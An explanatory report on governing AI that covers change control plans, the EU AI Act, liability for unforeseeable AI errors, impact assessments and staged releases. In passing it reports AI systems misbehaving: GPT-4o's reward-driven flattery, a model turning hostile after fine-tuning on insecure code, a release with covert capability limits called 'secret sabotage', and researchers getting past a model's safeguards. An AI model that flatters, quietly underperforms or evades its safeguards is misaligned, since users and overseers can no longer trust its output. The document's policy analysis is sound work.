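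The FDA has developed a similar idea in more detail. Normally, a maker that significantly changes an authorised device must apply again. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application and later make the planned changes without reapplying. The FDA's guidance for AI devices recommends that the plan describe each change, explain how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the new version, and assess the risks and benefits of the changes, including their combined effect.

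Suppose a company has clearance for software that finds severe eye disease in photographs from one type of camera, and plans to add a second type. Its plan could require the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the new version's detection rate to be at least 90% for severe cases photographed with the new camera. If the software finds 372 of 400 severe cases, its detection rate is 93% and the bottom of the interval is about 90.5%, so the company can release the update. If it finds 93 of 100, the rate is the same but the bottom of the interval is about 88%, so the company has to collect more photographs or drop the change. The plan should also fix the number of cases, or the company could keep testing until it got a lucky result.

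The company would still need a new review to use the software for a different disease, because a plan can't change what the device is for. Changing the plan itself would generally require a new review too.

Change control plans work best for the kind of change that D'Amour and colleagues studied, where an expert can identify the new camera and knows what to measure. A plan that required every update to pass OpenAI's existing tests would not have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o, because none of those tests measured flattery.

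### Rules for the models themselves

For the largest general-purpose models, the Act's rules depend on computing power as well as purpose. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and the Commission can add models below that figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. It must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

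This trigger doesn't depend on a list of uses, so it partly answers the objection that rules require someone to predict what may go wrong. But the definition of a systemic risk still depends partly on foreseeability. The risk must come from the model's most advanced capabilities and be able to spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, rights or society. A harm that nobody could have foreseen may therefore fall outside the definition until it has happened.

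What counts as reasonably foreseeable can change as testing improves. Before OpenAI described its automated audit of simulated conversations, a developer could plausibly have said it had no way to look for problems such as calculator hacking. That excuse is now weaker for a developer that has similar data but skips such an audit.

In 2026, EU lawmakers took another approach and banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers any other system that can produce such images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A provider therefore can't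 avoid the ban just by saying that its image generator has another purpose. This approach works for systems with many purposes, but only when lawmakers can name the harm in advance.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
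| Ban on systems that make the images described above | 2 December 2026 |
| Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are high-risk because they are, or are safety parts of, regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay does not apply to the duties on general-purpose models. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mostly provided extra time.

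The delay may also discourage updates. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A company with an old hiring tool can therefore avoid a conformity assessment by leaving the design alone, even if a new version would be fairer.

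### Foreseeability in negligence

These rules don't compensate people injured by a system, so American victims often sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Foreseeability can matter to several of these requirements, because courts are reluctant to blame people for accidents they could not have expected.

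People value learning systems partly because they find solutions that a person would miss, but this means designers can't foresee everything the systems will do. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) gives the example of C-Path, a program that examined breast cancer tissue and found that features of the supporting tissue around the tumour predicted a patient's chances better than features of the cancer cells. Scherer warned that if courts decide a system's later learning was too unforeseeable to blame on its designer, victims may have no way to get compensation.

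Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that courts can avoid this result by describing harms more broadly. In one example, an agent that schedules operations wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The developer will say that nobody could have predicted the particular chain of events inside the agent. Abungu sides with the family, who will say that anyone could have predicted that a scheduling agent might delay urgent treatment. In Abungu's view, when courts decide whether the developer owed a duty, they should treat injuries caused by an agent's malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable. They should leave the detailed facts until they decide whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

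Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, whose work Abungu discusses, also want courts to focus on the general kind of harm. Abungu adds that developers should bear the risk because their own "abstraction choices" make AI hard to predict. In Abungu's view, developers chose accuracy and efficiency over systems they could understand, and gave up direct control so that agents could work alone, so it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

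This argument is stronger for some choices than for others. A developer can choose whether to let an agent place orders without approval, but it can't choose to build an equally capable language model whose workings people fully understand, because nobody knows how to make one. It can still choose whether to release the model and for what uses, which may be enough to justify making it pay. Abungu's proposal also covers only physical and mental injury under American negligence law, and only agents that need little or no supervision.

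*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, accepts more of the developers' case. It argues that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors, which creates a "foreseeability gap" because the usual categories of liability law assume errors are foreseeable. It proposes basing liability on why the AI failed, which would require developers to prioritize recording the provenance of their workflows.

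This approach would suit some failures well. OpenAI could trace GPT-4o's flattery to changes in its reward, and Cursor found the flaws that had taught its model to make broken tool calls. The approach would not suit a case where two copies of a model differ only in their random seed and one of them fails, because even perfect records may show no cause other than chance. Abungu's test doesn't require an explanation of the mechanism, so a victim could use it without access to the developer's records, but it gives developers less reason to keep good records.

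### A doubled dose

An insurer's chatbot and a pharmacy's software could each work as intended but together double a patient's dose. The chatbot might write its orders in a format that the pharmacy's software nearly always reads correctly. But for one rare drug, sold in two strengths, the software picks the wrong strength, and the patient ends up in hospital.

In a negligence case, the insurer would argue that nobody could have foreseen a mix-up over this drug. A court that followed Abungu's approach would reject this argument, because ordering errors are an obvious way for such an agent to hurt people. The patient would still have to show that the insurer was careless.

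American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a sensible company would have expected a 1% chance each year of an overdose causing $5 million of harm, or $50,000 a year on average. Having a pharmacist approve every order would have cost $200,000 a year, so by this standard the insurer was not careless to do without one. Testing the two programs together would have cost $10,000 and halved the risk, preventing an average of $25,000 of harm a year, so the insurer should have done it.

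Even then, the patient may lose. The test would have used 10,000 typical orders, and the rare drug appears in one order in 50,000. The chance that the test would have included it is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The insurer was careless, but to prove that this caused the injury, the patient normally has to show that the missing test would more likely than not have prevented it, and an 18% chance is far too low.

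The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes strict liability, which means that a manufacturer must pay if its defective product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, so a system that gives patients the wrong dose would probably count as defective.

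The court must consider all the circumstances, and the directive lists several that matter for AI. One is the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council write that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Another is the "reasonably foreseeable" effect of other products used with it. The insurer might argue that the mix-up with the pharmacy's software was not foreseeable, but the dose was still wrong, and this factor is only one on a non-exhaustive list.

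The patient must ordinarily prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if they fail to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that the patient shows is likely, even if the patient can't explain how the model works. The companies can try to rebut either presumption.

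If the combined ordering service was defective, the insurer would probably have to pay as its manufacturer. The model's developer could also be liable if the model was a defective component, and the patient could then claim the full amount from either company. But if the model did what its developer had specified, it may not have been defective. This is hard on the company that connected the two programs, though that company was also best placed to test them together.

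The result is less certain if the chatbot only gives advice and the patient acts on it. The directive covers software but not information, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper defective. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A company could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also only information. The patient could reply that the software was unsafe because it produced that advice.

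The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't create liability under it on their own. The patient with the doubled dose could therefore claim under the directive, but a job applicant whom the same model unfairly rejected would have to rely on other laws.

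### Defects that nobody could discover

The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) applies the new rules to products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives as the deadline for EU countries to bring their own laws into line. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. A model already on the market could come under the new rules later if it is substantially modified, even by an update or its own learning, because the law then treats it as a new product.

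Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably appeared after they sold the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect comes from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. A company that supplies a safe model in January can't use this defence if its own update makes the model dangerous in June.

Article 11(2) leaves in place a separate defence, in Article 11(1)(e), for defects that scientists could not yet discover. The manufacturer has to prove that the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just to itself, was not enough to reveal the defect. The directive refers to knowledge when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. On the most natural reading, a developer that still runs its model can't rely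 on the state of knowledge at launch if researchers later find a way to detect the fault.

The insurer would probably fail with this defence, because ordering every drug once in a trial would have revealed the mistake and required no scientific discovery. The defence might be stronger for a model that became hostile after training on insecure code in 2024, before Betley and colleagues published their result. Few people expected that effect, but the researchers found it by fine-tuning a model and asking it questions, which others could have done earlier. A court would have to decide whether a defect is undiscoverable when a method for finding it exists but nobody has thought of using it. If the court decides that such a defect is discoverable, the defence will rarely help AI developers.

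The directive also lets countries remove the defence. They can keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission, or introduce new ones for specific types of product where the public interest justifies it. A developer could therefore be liable for an undiscoverable defect in one EU country but not another.

### Would more liability make companies more careful?

A common objection to making companies pay for harms nobody could foresee is that they can't take precautions against them, so liability only raises their costs and may lead them to withdraw useful products. Several American vaccine makers left the market in the 1980s as lawsuits multiplied. In response, Congress set up a fund in 1986 that pays injured people without proof of fault.

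The first half of the objection is partly wrong, because some precautions work against many causes. A pharmacist who approves each order may catch a wrong dose caused by a strange abbreviation, a software update or something nobody has thought of. In the negligence case, the insurer could skip this precaution without being liable because the expected benefit seemed too small. If the insurer knew it would pay for every overdose, it still wouldn't use the pharmacist at those prices, but it would have more reason to check whether it had underestimated the risk.

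The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that liability affects how much a company does as well as how carefully it does it. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the remaining accidents, so it has no financial reason to limit their number by selling less. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, so an insurer that doesn't know how its AI agent will behave might start with a hundred customers instead of a million.

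The worry that strict liability will drive useful products off the market is harder to answer. Suppose a medicine-checking chatbot earns its owner €1 million a year, causes one serious injury that costs €2 million, and prevents three others of the same size. Society gains €5 million, but under strict liability the owner pays for the injury and receives nothing for the ones the chatbot prevented. The owner therefore loses €1 million and may shut the service down. It could raise its price, or sell the service to health insurers, which save money when people stay well. Neither solution is certain to work, especially when the owner can't estimate the risk and so can't tell what to charge.

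Keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects protects companies from some of this uncertainty, but it leaves the loss with the injured person, who could foresee the harm no better than the manufacturer. The directive allows countries to set up compensation funds for victims who can't recover from any company, preferably without using public money. A fund that collected a small fee from every AI provider could pay these victims without making one developer cover the whole loss, though it would also give that developer less reason to prevent further unforeseen harm.

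## How much can an impact assessment anticipate?

An impact assessment is meant to find harm while a project is still a plan, whereas liability law deals with harm after it happens. The method comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, federal agencies must study the likely effects of a major project, such as a motorway, before they approve it. The agency describes the motorway and works out who and what it will affect. It lists the effects, rates how serious they are, and plans how to avoid or reduce the worst ones. It publishes the study so that other people can object, and may have to revise it if the plans change.

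Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, calls impact assessments by far the most common instrument in the new law of AI. Lawmakers borrowed the method partly because AI, like pollution, can do a little harm to a great many people, none of whom can easily prove the cause. But a motorway is easier to assess than a broad AI system because it has a fixed route and one main use.

### Canada's questionnaire

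Canada has one of the oldest compulsory assessments for AI. Its rules on automated decisions took effect in April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), and departments including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have used the assessment since then. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last revised in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it.

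Suppose a department wants software to sort disability benefit applications into those that staff can approve quickly and those that need a closer look. The last column gives invented scores for the department's answers about risk.

| Subject | Questions | Maximum score | Benefit software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
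| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The benefit software scores 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything above that.

The department can lower the score with its answers about mitigation, which are worth up to 77 points. If it earns at least 62 of them (80%), it can deduct 15% from the risk score. The benefit software would then score 76.5, or 45%, and drop to Level II. With 61 points it would get no deduction. A department just short of the threshold therefore has a strong reason to add one more safeguard, while a department with 20 points could double them without lowering its risk score.

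The level determines how much expert review a system needs and how far people must be involved in its decisions. Guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) allows reviewers from government, universities, civil society or outside companies, and recommends consulting affected groups at Levels II to IV where possible. Some duties apply at every level, such as taking legal advice, monitoring results and giving people a way to challenge a decision. The level can add few duties beyond these. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that handles employment insurance work, the department had to explain the main factors behind a decision in plain language. The score triggered no requirements for staff training, continuity planning or approval before the system could operate.

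A department fills in the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into production, then publishes the second version. The rules of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) required it to update the assessment when the system's functions or scope changed. It must now also review the assessment on a schedule because the Secretariat acknowledges that the risks are "difficult to fully anticipate during the development of a system". If staff began using the benefit software to look for fraud, the department would have to assess it again.

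The questionnaire can understate the risk of rented models, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule gives the department little or no credit for safeguards it can't confirm, but it also makes a system look safer when its risks are unknown. Suppose the department rents its model from a company that won't discuss the algorithm or the training data, and its score falls from 90 points to 78 as a result. The score is then 46%, which moves the software from Level III to Level II, although only the department's knowledge has changed. If unknown risks received the highest score instead, the department would have a reason to press the company for answers.

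Tan and colleagues call the Canadian questionnaire comprehensive but say it lacks a well-defined classification of impacts for users and doesn't examine the system in detail. They contrast it with a Microsoft framework that lists 38 kinds of harm, with example questions for each. Departments also had trouble knowing when they had done enough. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Canadian rules, said in parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca that people wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one.

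### Duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from some organisations that use high-risk systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the organisation must describe how it will use it, for how long and how often. It must also describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. It must then send the results to a national authority.

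This year's amendments to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let organisations refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights is only a minimum, so national authorities may demand a more rigorous study.

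American federal agencies already have a similar duty. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told them to assess every "high-impact" use of AI, meaning any use whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The assessment must cover the AI's purpose, data, likely effects and costs, and include a schedule for repeating it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk. An agency that doesn't meet the requirements must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

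| | Canada | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | Mainly public bodies and public services that use high-risk systems | Federal agencies with high-impact uses, except intelligence agencies |
| In force | Yes | From December 2027 | Yes, with full compliance due by April 2026 |
| Outcome | A published score and level | A description sent to a national authority | A reviewed document with a signature |
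| When to update | On a schedule, and when functions or scope change | When the user considers it out of date | Periodically, and after significant modifications |

None of these duties would cover the refund chatbot, because the insurer is a private company and the chatbot is not high-risk under European law. If the insurer used AI to price health policies, the EU rules would require an assessment, but only of the system's use "in line with its intended purpose".

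### Tools with no particular use

All three duties begin with a particular use or decision, and a general-purpose model isn't tied to one. The US Department of Energy faced this problem at its Oak Ridge laboratory with Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can help with almost any office task. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the department first listed two Copilot products as high-impact but later reversed the listing, which exempted them from the requirements. The change is defensible, because no single decision rests mainly on a general assistant. But staff can use the assistant for hundreds of decisions that the agency may then never assess.

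Hiring shows how much depends on the definition of "high-impact." OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for screening job applicants. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office said in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The two positions are compatible if a person actually makes the decision. However, OMB warns that human oversight alone doesn't stop a use from being high-impact, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a manager weighed an AI summary or simply followed it.

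Researchers are even further from the eventual uses. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a separate statement on the wider effects of their work, and the next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. Someone who has found a faster way to train models can say little about its consequences that isn't also true of AI in general.

An agency that knows exactly how it will use a model may still know little about the model itself. OMB says an agency without access to the code or training data can send queries and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. The first method has the limits of a small sample. The second also relies on the vendor's honesty, and OMB separately tells agencies to make sure vendors don't train their systems on the test data.

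### Dividing the work

The developer and the customer could split the assessment. The developer can describe what the model does well and badly, how it was tested and what changes with each version, while the customer can describe who will use it, for what, and what happens when it is wrong. In the insurer's case, the developer would report how often the model gives wrong answers about medicines, and the insurer would estimate how many of its own customers might act on them.

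Having the developer study the model once for all its customers could save a lot of effort. Suppose a full assessment takes 50 days, 30 of them spent on the model. A hundred customers working separately would spend 5,000 days. If the developer studied the model once and each customer spent 20 days on its own use, the total would be 2,030 days. The saving would be smaller in practice, because each customer would still have to repeat some of the tests with its own prompts and fine-tuning.

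The EU's amendments move in this direction. When a customer turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now share technical documents and known limitations and failure modes, and give the customer enough access to test the system. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, even though the customers who ignore that sentence most need the information. A separate rule, which is harder to escape, requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information and access the maker needs.

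Developers also need to learn from their customers how a system is being used. Tan and colleagues point out that companies providing machine learning platforms often can't see their customers' data, and so can't tell whether customers are using the system to cause harm. If the insurer never reports that people are asking about medicines, the developer has no particular reason to test the model on the medicines the insurer's customers take.

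### How accurate are the forecasts?

Environmental assessments have been around long enough that people have compared their predictions with what later happened. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions about 28 British projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. Only 488 could be checked, and 383 of those (79%) were accurate or nearly so.

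Confirmed successes make up 44% of all the predictions. If every prediction that was too vague or too poorly documented to check was also right, the figure would be 88%. The uncertainty about these unchecked predictions is therefore larger than the measured error.

American auditors had met the same problem in the 1980s, when they checked 239 forecasts from 29 environmental statements. About 30% of the effects were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. Few forecasts were simply wrong, and the auditors found even fewer effects that nobody had anticipated. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to list harms in advance, but the auditors may have missed some unanticipated effects, because it is much easier to check a written forecast than to discover an effect that nobody wrote down.

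Australian results were less reassuring. Predictions that gave a testable number averaged 44% accuracy. The average was 33% where the effect turned out worse than predicted, which is where people most needed a warning, and 53% where it was as predicted or milder. Part of that difference is built in, because the second group includes the predictions that were exactly right.

Forecasts of benefits can also be wrong. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compares the promised and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia. It notes that officials often decide such benefits outweigh the environmental damage, but rarely check whether the benefits arrived.

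A company has more reason to estimate a project's impact carefully, or at least to avoid estimating low, if it must pay for exceeding the estimate. The Conversation's *1 in 5 fossil fuel projects overshoot their original estimations for emissions* discusses an analysis of Australian projects by the campaign group ACF. If the law had held companies to the estimates on which officials approved their projects, those that exceeded them would have had to surrender more than 24 million carbon credits, worth over A$290 million.

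No one seems to have done a comparable audit for AI, checking the harms listed in published assessments against later incidents. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's practice of forecasting rates of misbehaviour and comparing them with the rates seen in real use, but those forecasts concern the model's replies, not what happens to people afterwards. AI assessors will probably do worse than environmental ones, because a model and its uses change much more than a finished motorway does.

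An assessment of AI could at least contain predictions that somebody can check. The insurer could predict that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers about medicines will be wrong, rather than that "some customers may receive inaccurate health information", which can hardly turn out false. A pharmacist could then review 3,000 randomly chosen answers. If all 3,000 were right, that would support the prediction at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If the pharmacist found 20 errors, the insurer would know its assessment had been much too optimistic.

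Listing a harm is also not enough to prevent it, as OpenAI found when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Do assessments change anything?

Kaminski argues that lawmakers rely too heavily on impact assessments, and that the method has known faults. Assessors tend to concentrate on harm they can measure. An agency assessing facial recognition will probably work on the error rate and neglect the unquantified effect of watching everybody in a public square, which a more accurate system would make worse. Assessors also tend to assume that the agency will use the technology and only needs to improve it.

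Officials may also treat what they don't know as if it were safe. Kaminski gives the example of nuclear regulators who assumed that solid waste would stay in its underground store, though they knew they couldn't be sure. The rock turned out to have cracks that let through water, which can carry plutonium. Canada's instruction to give unknown risks the lowest score could lead to the same mistake. Kaminski suggests making companies plan for several worst cases, and wants regulators to use other tools too, including licences they can withdraw and monitoring after release. The law has moved some way in that direction since Kaminski wrote in 2023. OMB's rules, for example, combine the assessment with continued monitoring and a duty to stop.

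Critics also say that organisations complete assessments as paperwork, without changing what they do. The American deadline of 3 April 2026 gave this criticism some support. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found that several, including the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor published an update. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Months later, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the tax service had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

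Defenders reply that even an imperfect assessment creates a record, makes a particular person responsible and can stop a project. The American rules did stop some projects. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development, and completed the required entries for 90 others. It isn't clear how many of the withdrawn systems were dangerous and how many were just not useful enough to justify the paperwork. Other agencies found it easier to reclassify systems as not high-impact. Besides the Copilot products, the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system in this way.

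The record is most useful when outsiders can act on it. Among large American transport and energy projects that needed a full environmental statement and completed their federal study between 2010 and 2018, 28% faced a lawsuit before development began, and most of those suits alleged a breach of the assessment law. The risk of a lawsuit gives agencies a strong reason to take the study seriously. It also has a drawback, since nearly two-thirds of solar energy projects were sued, the highest rate of any project type.

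The AI rules give outsiders less power, but publication still helps. In April 2026 the US Small Business Administration was one of several agencies that reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general told the agency to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

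## What does releasing a system in stages reveal and prevent?

People assessing a system's impact before release have to guess how it will be used. In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a few people first and widens access in steps, pausing between steps to study what happens and correct problems. This replaces some of the guesses with observations. Staged release helps most if the developer can still withdraw the system after finding a problem, which depends on the form in which people receive it.

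### From internal use to downloads

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks the ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. More open releases let outsiders study the model more thoroughly but leave the developer with less control over it. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests.

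| Who has access | What the developer can observe | What it can limit | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | All use, if it keeps records | Who uses the model, and with what tools | Access, but not effects outside the company |
| Selected partners, by hosted access | Requests, and whatever the partners report | Who qualifies, and for what purpose | Each partner's access |
| Anyone, by hosted access | Requests, as far as privacy rules allow | Topics, tools and number of requests | Access, for one user or for everyone |
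| Anyone who downloads the weights | Only what users choose to make public | Very little, since users can remove filters | Nothing that people have already copied |

A fully open release adds the training data and code, so other people can examine how the developer made the model and build similar ones.

A developer can also give the weights only to selected partners, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers share things with colleagues. The risk grows with the number of partners. If each of two hundred partners has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 87%.

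In 2022 the company Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before it released the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI had planned to release them anyway, so the leak mainly shortened its time to prepare. Solaiman says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned over the next nine months.

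| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Readers who found its fake news credible |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 66% |
| August | 774 million | About 75% |
| November | 1.5 billion | About 75% |

The last column comes from researchers at Cornell University, who had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article and picked the most readable results. Real Times articles scored about the same as the output of the two largest models. In a follow-up study, a program instead of a person selected the outputs, and the largest model was only slightly more convincing than the second largest. Many readers noticed mistakes in the stories but explained them away.

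Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The models wrote fairly consistently in the style of each ideology, and an existing detector recognised little of their output. Researchers at the University of Texas studied how to detect text from fine-tuned models, and others at the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. OpenAI found in its own bias tests, for example, that GPT-2 associated "criminal" with men.

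OpenAI built a detector that could tell the largest model's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy. The experiments behind it show a weakness of releasing smaller versions of a model first. A detector trained on the smallest version's text was 99% accurate on that version but only 79% accurate on the largest. Training on the largest version's text raised the latter figure to 96%. A website that had prepared for the largest model by training a detector on the smallest one's text would therefore have missed a lot of machine-written text or wrongly flagged many people's writing.

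OpenAI gave its private partners early access to the larger models, which let them measure what those models could do. The public releases showed what people wanted to do with such a model, including completing code, correcting grammar, and writing poems and games.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people talking about misusing the model, but hardly any had the skill to do it, and the talk had declined by May. OpenAI could not observe skilled criminals or governments in the same way, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

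Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 for publicity, and complained that other researchers couldn't check its claims without the full model. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built the fake-news generator GROVER, argued that releasing such models helps defenders because a generator is the best detector of its own text. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, since a different kind of model detected GPT-2's text better than GPT-2 did.

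Withholding the model also could not stop others from building a similar one. Students at Brown University published one before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich who had planned to do the same changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI mostly could not find out how far along such projects were, so it had to choose its release dates without knowing how long the delay would matter.

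It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI would have seen little misuse of the smaller versions whether caution had worked or GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) warns that a lack of misuse so far may only mean that nobody has made a technology easy to use. Its example is Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video, which had existed for three years without becoming an easy product. Once misuse is easy and profitable, it is much harder to stop. Solaiman and colleagues expected that someone would eventually build a simple tool for mass-producing text but could not predict when, and nine months of watching amateurs on forums could not settle that.

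### Nine weeks between Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic staged its 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was ahead of the trend, by limiting who could use it. On 7 April it gave the model only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare, so it could be useful even if Anthropic learned nothing from it. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

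On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model, and that it spent part of that time building new ones. Smaller AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. It gave Glasswing partners the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, as Claude Mythos 5.

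Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models, including from business customers, for 30 days so that it could recognise attacks spread over many requests. A developer that hosts a model can study how people use it only if it keeps such records, and customers give up some privacy as a result.

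The general release quickly exposed problems that the restricted one had not resolved. Fable 5 had a hidden limit on its usefulness for AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed this policy in one day, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Security teams looking for software flaws would have been unlikely to encounter such a limit or complain about it.

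Two days later, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) had a program sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got a reply just before 6:58 that evening, Pacific time, and an error at 6:59.

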